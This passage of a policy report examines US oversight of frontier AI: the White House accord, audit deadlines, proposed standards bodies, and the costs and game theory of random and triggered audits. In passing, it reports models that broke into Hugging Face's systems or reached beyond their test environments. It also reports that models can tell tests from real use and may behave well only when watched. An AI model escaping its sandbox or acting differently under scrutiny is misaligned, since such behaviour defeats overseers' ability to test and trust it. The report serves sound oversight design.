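Illinois has offered a way to avoid the conflict. A developer may follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's rules if the emergency management agency has judged it equivalent. Voluntary federal measures would not qualify, because the federal rule must require independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's. Those audits must also cover incident reporting, which the state's own audit leaves out.

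## The White House accord and the proposed standards body

Illinois requires outside audits by law, but at the federal level developers have so far only promised them. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document named after the term Trump now wants federal agencies to use for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The list includes Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but not Amazon or Microsoft, which signed it.

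The signing followed several incidents that had worried the public. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Anthropic and Meta also reported models that had reached beyond their test environments. In a September poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (cited in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

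### The four commitments

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also make sure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
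3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord gives outside auditors a fairly narrow task. In its reviews of Anthropic, METR assessed whether the evidence supported the company's conclusion about risk. An auditor under the accord, by contrast, could report that a company's monitoring works as designed, even if the design overlooks the main danger. The wording also allows for an "evaluator" who tests the models, so a company could ask for more, but it is not obliged to.

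The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that turning the commitments into law may eventually make sense. For now the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

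### The December deadlines

The accord set no dates. On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). By mid-October it had adopted a charter (Ashley Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its members met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on a timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

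| By | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

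According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will only "aim to" hold the board meeting. Stan, writing on 6 December, notes that all the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards for the auditors to check. An auditor hired on the last permitted day would have only a month before the board meeting. METR took three weeks to review one report on one model, so the first board reviews will probably depend mostly on what the companies' own staff tell the directors.

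Even so, the auditors should be in place a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins. A company that lied about having an auditor would also take some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive the public, but there is no set penalty for openly breaking the promise.

### What the accord leaves undefined

*The giant loophole in the White House AI deal* (Desai, 2026), published in *Fortune*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells such assessments. The accord also does not specify how long an audit may take or what the public gets to read. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires a company to publish the findings.

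Two companies could therefore both keep their promise and announce that they had hired an external auditor by the deadline, even if the audits were very different. One might hire the consultants who designed its controls, give them two weeks with one model, and file their letter with the board. The other might let a non-profit question its staff for months and publish a critical report.

It is also unclear whether existing arrangements would count under the accord. METR has a team inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has agreements with four evaluators. These groups mostly study whether models might act against people's wishes, while the accord's controls also cover biological and chemical risks. Apollo's placement at OpenAI ends after four months, and the accord does not specify how often a company must repeat an audit.

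Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of business relationships before work begins, independent checks on audit quality, and reports that state what they excluded. These rules would help readers distinguish the two audits in the example. Some of them would also help Schellman, because an accredited assurance firm could meet formal qualifications more easily than a small research non-profit. Regardless of that interest, readers can verify the gaps she describes by checking the accord for definitions.

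She cites one product that combines the skills she thinks an audit needs. The American accountants' professional body and AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI systems, have paired SOC 2, a standard examination of a firm's data controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Testing every quarter would catch more changes than a single visit. But the accord covers questions such as whether a developer would notice a model trying to escape its control, and customers who buy AI agents need different assurances.

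### Government testing before release

The federal government also has its own voluntary programme. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump encouraged developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, but the White House dropped that request after companies complained, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*.

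The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a classified set of tests. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, then uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also provides for some operators of critical infrastructure to get limited early access, so they can prepare for a model that is good at finding security flaws. It forbids agencies from requiring a licence or advance approval for AI products.

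Thirty days is about 21 working days, roughly twice what METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. Government testers can also compare a model's abilities with classified information about what foreign hackers or weapons programmes are trying to do, which a private evaluator normally can't.

In practice, companies may not feel free to refuse. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public after negotiations and tests with the Commerce Department.

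The government did not publish the framework behind the programme. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to release it. The groups ranged from the right-leaning, free-market Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They argued that the public should know the rules of a process that can delay or restrict access to important technology, that Congress needed the framework to write good laws, and that keeping it between the government and the largest companies put smaller developers at a disadvantage.

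There is a good case for keeping tests secret, because published questions about hacking or weapons could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass. ARI and its allies accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but asked for the standards, structure and procedures. The government could publish how long a review lasts, who receives the results and what happens after a bad result without revealing test questions. Without those details, the public learns very little from a company's statement that the government tested its model.

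### A FINRA for AI

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent body to do this testing. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and licenses people who sell securities. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The law requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA.

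Under the staged plan in Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the standards body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, attempts to bypass safeguards, and signs of deception.

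The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write them at first, but the body would later create its own and keep them private so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Outside auditors could help assess models and design new tests. Once the process had proved reliable, a model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States. The body might also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger grew.

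Industry would provide most of the money. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board and hoped the body could start work before the end of the year.

An AI standards body could adopt FINRA's funding, supervision and mixed board fairly directly, but FINRA's methods would be harder to copy. A FINRA examiner can compare a broker's records with a written rule, whereas Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. They add that FINRA's examinations have never yielded findings that matter to national security in their own right. A body with early access to every leading company's models would soon hold many such findings and would attract foreign spies.

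The number of members matters too. FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, so it could lose one without much harm to its budget. If the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index paid equal shares, each would supply 11% of the budget, and one leaving in protest would create a serious shortfall. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that companies commit funding and access to their models, including unreleased ones, for several years so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

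### The companies' own plan

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) described the idea as gaining momentum within a week, and the White House was reportedly reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The White House drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support inside the administration. In September, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) relayed a report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had advised Trump against such a body. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had also publicly questioned new AI rules. Meta and Nvidia both later joined the accord.

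Google, OpenAI and Anthropic continued working on a standards body without the government. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that they had started talking before Amodei's essay of 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work three days after the essay (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

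李's Chinese summary of that report, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists four tasks planned for SAFA: supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting safety incidents, specifying how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certifying auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members thought that CAISI, the federal testing body, lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models, and wanted SAFA to add to its work.

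| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | SEC | US government | None |
| Who takes part | Brokerage firms, by law | Frontier developers, first by choice and later as a condition of release | Undecided; Meta and many open-source developers not expected in the first round |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Majority independent | Candidates for senior posts under discussion |
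| Response to a bad result | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Eventually, no release in the United States | Not set out |

SAFA would thus lack the two features that give FINRA most of its power, compulsory membership and a government supervisor. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that SAFA's enforcement powers remain undefined. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, which the same three companies founded with Microsoft in 2023, doubted that another organisation would solve the problem. This person thought that companies and politicians sometimes create new bodies in response to public concern.

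SAFA could fill some of the gaps in the accord, especially by defining who is qualified to audit. But the companies under audit would control the body that approves their auditors, and SAFA may not exist until after the December hiring deadline. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, although the working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Both know the subject well, but Barnes would be advising a body that might certify METR, and Christiano one that sets standards for OpenAI.

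### Who should do the testing

All three chief executives want outsiders to examine frontier models before release, but they disagree about who should make the final decision (Axios, *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, 2026). Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, and wants it to have the power from the start to block releases. Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews by an industry-funded body. Altman proposes an American-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries as well as companies, and those that did not comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

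A government tester can use secret intelligence, stop a launch and compel a company to cooperate, and developers cannot cut its income. Fable 5 left the market because a government acted on an outside finding. But officials had no established procedure, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating Fable 5's return. Governments also struggle to hire the right people. Nguyen and Tabassi, who formerly held senior AI posts at the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, write with Duffy that expertise has increasingly moved into private companies.

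Political pressure is another risk. Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who signed the accord, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times. This does not show that the donation affected any decision about OpenAI, but a federal agency's independence would need protection from donors as well as company lobbyists.

Supporters of an industry body think it could solve the staffing problem by paying salaries close to those at AI companies. It could also buy enough computing for large tests and, without waiting for Congress, replace tests that had become too easy for models. Every developer would take the same tests, making results easier to compare. Critics object that people who pay for a judgment tend to influence it. Nguyen and colleagues compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies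 that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. An independent majority on the board helps, but they warn of "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire interests that pull them away from the public's priorities.

An industry body could also write rules that suit its largest members. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification, but a start-up or an open-source project may not. Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier, which would protect most small developers, but they would lose the exemption if they built a model good enough to compete with the largest companies.

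Competing private auditors could start soonest, and the accord relies on them. Several firms with different methods are less likely to miss a problem than a single official tester, and a developer would find it harder to influence all of them. But because the firms compete for clients, a developer can choose the one it expects to be lenient. Certification alone would not prevent this. Gujarat's certified pollution auditors filed false reports until the experiment stopped factories from choosing and paying them and added repeat measurements. SAFA's reported tasks include certifying auditors, but not assigning them, paying them or repeating their work.

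Nguyen and colleagues propose that funders outside the industry pay for defining "safe" and "tested", that AI companies pay for shared testing tools, and that institutions with a public mission run the evaluations. Developers would then have no financial hold over the people who write the standards. They suggest pairing the research organisation RAND, for its experience with classified work, with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. The plan needs a large source of neutral money, though, and they acknowledge that no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. They would therefore label early results as provisional and certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a model on a particular day.

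A combined system is possible, because Hassabis's own plan includes work for federal laboratories, the standards body and private auditors. Given the Gujarat results, a central body may be most useful for choosing the auditors and checking a sample of their findings. Even a good central body would need someone with legal authority to act when a company ignored a serious finding.

### Proposals in Congress

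Only Congress can grant most of that authority. The FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would require leading developers to admit embedded evaluators, whereas under the accord each company decides which evaluators to hire and what to show them. A legal right of entry would stop a company from shutting out every evaluator after an unfavourable report, though individual evaluators would still need protection from being replaced.

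The White House has proposed legislation that would override state AI laws and promote innovation without creating new regulatory bodies, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. The entry's summary is machine-generated and awaits an editor's review. If it is accurate, the plan rules out the agency Amodei wants. It could still allow a private body like SAFA or a larger role for CAISI, which already exists.

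The FRONTIER Act and the White House plan could be compatible, since Congress could override state laws and require embedded evaluators in the same statute. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, outside audits in the United States would depend mainly on developers' voluntary promises.

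## A year of checks on one developer: frequency and cost

The White House accord leaves open how often an outside auditor should return. The answer depends largely on price, as a worked example can show. A fictional developer puts out one release a month. Its four major releases are new models, launched in January, April, July and October. The other eight are minor updates, such as a little extra training or a looser filter. A pooled fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose pays an outside body to check the developer.

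### The schedule and the budget

The outside body reads the documents and runs automated tests for all twelve releases. It also commissions a deeper audit, at AAL-1, for some of the major releases.

Nobody has published a price for the reading, but the labour is known. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three companies' system cards with a checklist for reporting biological and chemical tests. For most tests, two analysts independently judged every item. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, and each company could object to the result. If a card had five such tests with 20 items each, and each judgment took five minutes, two analysts would need about 17 hours. The meeting and the company's reply might bring the total to 40. At an assumed $100 an hour, checking a major release would cost $4,000.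 A minor update with a short notice might take eight hours, or $800.

AI could do a first reading cheaply. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an AI agent checked benchmark tasks for faults at an average cost of about $0.60 each. If a checklist item cost the same, 100 items would cost about $60, though people would still have to confirm the answers.

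The tests have better-documented prices. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), running one AI agent through eight benchmarks costs a median of about $800 in fees to the model's provider. Three passes, to average out chance, would cost about $2,400. The battery also needs a behavioural test such as Petri. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the cost of a default run only as a "non-trivial API spend", so its price has to be assumed. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or $1.84 each. A Petri conversation also involves an auditor and a judge, so the assumed price here is $3 per conversation.

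Repeated runs are worth paying for. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar but smaller tool and found that a safe model's score from a single run typically differed from its ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. With nine runs, the difference was 0.9 points. Ten runs of Petri's 181 scenarios would cost about $5,400. Adding the benchmarks and 20 hours for staff to read suspicious transcripts brings the total to roughly $10,000 per release.

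A much cheaper check can run every day. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test of whether a service is running the model it advertises. The tester records a statistical fingerprint of the model's answers once, for $0.06 to $0.96, and then compares new answers with it for $0.003 to $0.048 per check. The test reliably detected when one model had been substituted for another, but a small update to the same model would be harder to detect.

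| Check | When | Assumed cost each | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, major release | 4 times | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| Documents, minor update | 8 times | $800 | $6,400 |
| Test battery | 12 times | $10,000 | $120,000 |
| Identity of the model | Daily | Under $0.05, plus up to $1 per release | Under $30 |
| AAL-1 audit | One major release, chosen at random | $300,000–$600,000 | $300,000–$600,000 |
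| Total | | | About $440,000–$740,000 |

Auditing all four major releases would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million at Brundage and colleagues' estimated prices. The cheaper checks together cost about $142,000, less than half the lowest price of a single audit, and would bring the total to between $1.3 million and $2.5 million.

Of the cheaper items, the battery has the least certain cost. *EarlyEval* (2026) found that running one demanding software benchmark once cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model it priced. If the fees were three times the assumed amount, twelve batteries would cost about $310,000, as much as a cheap audit.

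### How random audits work

Game theorists began to study how to inspect with limited resources in the 1960s, when governments were negotiating arms control treaties. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes how the idea later spread to accounting and environmental surveillance. In an inspection game, the inspector can check only some of the time, and the party being inspected may profit from breaking the rules and plans around the inspections.

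*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) works through a simple case, ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger who always buys a ticket pays the fare, f. A passenger who never buys one pays a fine, b, if checked, which happens with probability p, so the average cost is pb. The two costs are equal when p = f/b. With a hypothetical fare of €3 and fine of €60, dodging the fare would cost more on average than buying a ticket if inspectors checked more than one passenger in 20.

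An AI auditor may look and still miss the problem. Let p be the probability that the outside body audits a given major release, and d the probability that an audit exposes a false claim in it. The body then catches a false release with probability pd and misses it with probability 1 − pd. If n releases contain false claims, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − pd)^n

Choosing one major release in four makes p = 0.25. If d = 0.6, the chance of catching any one false release is 15%. The chance of catching at least one is about 48% over four false releases and about 73% over eight, or two years' worth.

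*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to privacy audits. An auditor who examines eight of a company's 20 controls, and spots a fault in an examined control 80% of the time, has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three yearly audits. The book recommends improving detection and choosing targets better rather than adding auditors. Doubling p has the same effect in the formula as doubling d, but doubling p means buying another audit, whereas automated checks can raise the chance of detection for little money. If the documents and test battery alone exposed 10% of false releases, independently of the audits, the chance of at least one detection over four releases would rise from 48% to 66%.

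How the outside body draws releases for audit also matters. If it audits exactly one major release every year and all four contain false claims, its chance of detection is d, or 60%, which is better than 48%. But a developer audited in January would know that its next three launches would not be audited. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a similar problem, in which an inspector must spread a fixed number of visits over a longer period while the other side keeps track of them.

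Drawing separately for each release, with a one-in-four chance of a random audit, means the developer could be audited at any release during the year. The average yearly cost stays the same, but the cost in any one year becomes unpredictable. There is a 32% chance of no random audit and a 26% chance of two or more, so the fund would need a reserve. Spreading the draws over several developers would make the yearly total steadier.

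The outside body should announce the odds and keep the result of each draw secret until the developer has published its claims. *Audit Games* (2013) models a hospital checking how employees use patients' records. In the model, the auditor commits to a random strategy, the employee responds to it, and the auditor does better than in any equilibrium without the commitment.

### When misreporting stops paying

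Let G be the developer's gain from a false claim, for example from launching a month earlier, and L its loss if an audit exposes the claim. If the developer keeps the gain even after detection, lying brings in G − pdL on average. It stops paying when:

L > G / (pd)

With pd = 0.15, the loss must exceed about 6.7 times the gain. If detection also wipes out the gain, perhaps because a regulator withdraws the model at once, Avenhaus's version of the condition applies, and the loss must exceed G(1 − pd)/pd, or about 5.7 times the gain. Auditing every major release would reduce the first multiple from 6.7 to 1.7.

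Some existing penalties look small against these multiples. At a 15% chance of detection, Illinois's maximum of $1 million for a first violation would deter only lies worth less than $150,000. A fine of €300 million, the EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, would deter lies worth up to €45 million. Lost customers and lawsuits would add to both penalties, but nobody can estimate well by how much.

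Raising the penalty helps less if the auditor responds by checking less often. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses this "paradox of penalties": in the standard game, a higher penalty leads inspectors to inspect less, and the rate of compliance depends only on the inspectors' own costs and benefits. In laboratory experiments, people did inspect less when penalties rose, though offenders responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts. Fixing the probability of a check in advance prevents the auditor from cutting back.

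### Where the formula misleads

The assumed value of d is the weakest part of the calculation. A 60% detection rate may be reasonable for careless errors, but the deterrence condition concerns deliberate lies, which Brundage and colleagues do not expect an AAL-1 audit to catch. Even if d is 0.1 for such lies, the chance of detection over four releases falls to 10%, and the loss must exceed 40 times the gain to deter them. A single AAL-2 audit, at $1 million, might then be better value than several cheaper ones. If it raised d from 0.1 to 0.3, it would triple the chance of detection for 1.7 to 3.3 times the price.

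The formula also assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding the problem. Suppose instead that the auditor's method always exposes 60% of the possible kinds of false claim and never exposes the rest. The average value of d is still 0.6, but if a developer keeps making the same kind of false claim, the method may miss it every time. The chance of detection is then 41% over four releases and 54% over eight, and more audits cannot raise it above 60%.

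A known weakness of automated tests is that models can tell them from real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) showed models pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri test and one from real use, and asked which looked more real. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the test 2% of the time and GPT-5.5 chose it 1% of the time, while a perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time. Running the same tests on all twelve releases would repeat this weakness in every check.

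They tried a remedy in which the auditor drafts several versions of each message, a copy of the tested model criticises them, and the most lifelike version goes into the conversation. The figures rose to 7% and 6%. Longer conversations with more branches, using similar amounts of computing, turned up more worrying behaviour, but in less realistic settings. An outside body could use both methods, since they fail in different ways.

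Developers can also learn which records an auditor requests and which tests it favours. Avenhaus reports that Munich's city treasurer complained that fines recovered only about half the cost of the ticket inspectors, and suggests that regular fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors. If a developer's learning reduced d from 0.6 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 over four releases, the chance of at least one detection would be 38% instead of 48%. Changing auditors and keeping some tests private would slow the decline.

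The most serious problem is that detection may come too late. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) quotes the aim of nuclear inspections as deterrence "by the risk of early detection". A 73% chance of catching a developer within two years is of little use if its first false claim concerns a model that helps someone release a pathogen, and the chance of missing that first false claim is 85%. The deterrence condition also counts only the developer's losses, which cannot exceed what it owns, and omits harm to anyone else.

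For claims like that, the outside body should test every major release before launch, even if it can afford only a narrow test. Random audits better suit failures that a company can still correct, such as poor records or a skipped approval.

### What triggers add

A random draw ignores everything the outside body already knows. Triggers use that knowledge by requiring an audit when something specific happens:

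- **An incident.** A model escapes a test environment, or someone finds a way round its safeguards.
- **A large jump in capability.** The battery's scores rise by more than an agreed amount.
- **A changed safety framework.** The developer rewrites a danger threshold or drops a commitment.
- **A loosened safeguard.** The developer weakens a filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, even if the model stays the same.

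Avenhaus notes that in arms control, inspectors should put the most effort where a cheater would gain the most. Triggered audits roughly follow this principle. Reserving money for one triggered audit a year would bring the example's budget to between $740,000 and $1.34 million.

The outside body should compare each release with the last one audited, not the last one published, so that small updates don't add up unnoticed. Triggers alone would be too predictable, and a model may learn to behave well only when it expects scrutiny. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random audits to triggered ones for this reason. Random audits also show how well the triggers work, because a serious fault in a release that set off none of them means the list of triggers is incomplete.

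If only major releases can be drawn for an audit, the developer has a reason to label a major release as minor. Giving each of the eight minor updates a 5% chance of an audit would add an average of 0.4 audits a year, at a cost of $120,000 to $240,000.

False alarms could also lead the fund to pay for unnecessary audits. If the battery wrongly signals a change 5% of the time, twelve batteries a year have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Rerunning the battery after each alarm and acting only if both results agree would cut that chance to about 3%, provided the errors are independent. The daily identity check would raise about 18 false alarms a year at the same 5% rate, but repeating it costs a few cents.

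### A one-page record for every release

Twelve sets of results are useful only if readers can compare them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), the checklist that Reed and colleagues used, is the best starting point. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting biological and chemical benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The criteria fall into six groups: the threat a test addresses, how testers built and graded it, elicitation, the model's results, human or other baselines, and the conclusions. A card earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partially satisfies.

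A developer's choice of test version can hide progress between releases. In its card for o3, OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. The test's makers later ran both models on their recommended version, which asks for every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

Reed and colleagues found that none of the three cards they examined gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Under STREAM, a company may keep dangerous details private if an independent body has seen them and vouches for them in the card.

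STREAM's template is three pages long and covers one type of test. The shorter record below uses parts of it and adds fields for changes between releases, outside access and follow-up. The example is for the fictional developer's September update, and all its figures are invented.

| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Exact version, date, major or minor, and whether the tested model matches the public one | Model 3.2, 14 September, minor, match confirmed |
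| Changes | What is new in the model, safeguards, tools and safety framework | Looser biology filter; nothing else |
| Internal use | When staff began using it, and with which safeguards | 20 August, no biology filter |
| Claim | The developer's claim, and a result that would refute it | The filter stops novices getting help with weapons; more than 2% of harmful requests getting through |
| Test | Name, version, number of items and grader | Private request set, version 2, 500 items, same AI judge as in August |
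| Conditions | Tools, budget, attempts, and safeguards switched on | No tools, one attempt per request, all filters on |
| Result | Score with its uncertainty, the worst failures, and the last release's score | 3.0% got through (1.8–4.9%), two with complete instructions; 1.2% in August |
| Comparison | Human or other baseline | Internet search alone, not yet tested |
| Outside check | Who, what access, how long, who paid, and who could edit the findings | Fund's evaluator, black-box, five days, no editing by the developer |
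| Missing evidence | What the developer refused or redacted | List of customers exempt from the filter |
| Next step | Triggers, unresolved findings, corrections and deadlines | Loosened filter triggers an audit; August finding on access logs still open |

The internal-use field covers a period that launch-day checks miss. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* notes that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

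The result field should include the worst failures because an average can hide them. For the same reason, Gautam and colleagues report the rate of critical failures separately from the overall score. The test field lists the grader and version so that readers can see when scores stop being comparable. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* advises scoring both releases again if the scoring rules change.

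The outside body should fill in the record and give the developer a week to correct factual errors. It should not add the fields up into a score, since a developer could then offset a serious failure with complete paperwork. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM grades only the quality of reporting, and a card can satisfy every criterion while describing a badly designed test or a dangerous model. In the example, the September record is nearly complete and shows that the developer's claim failed.
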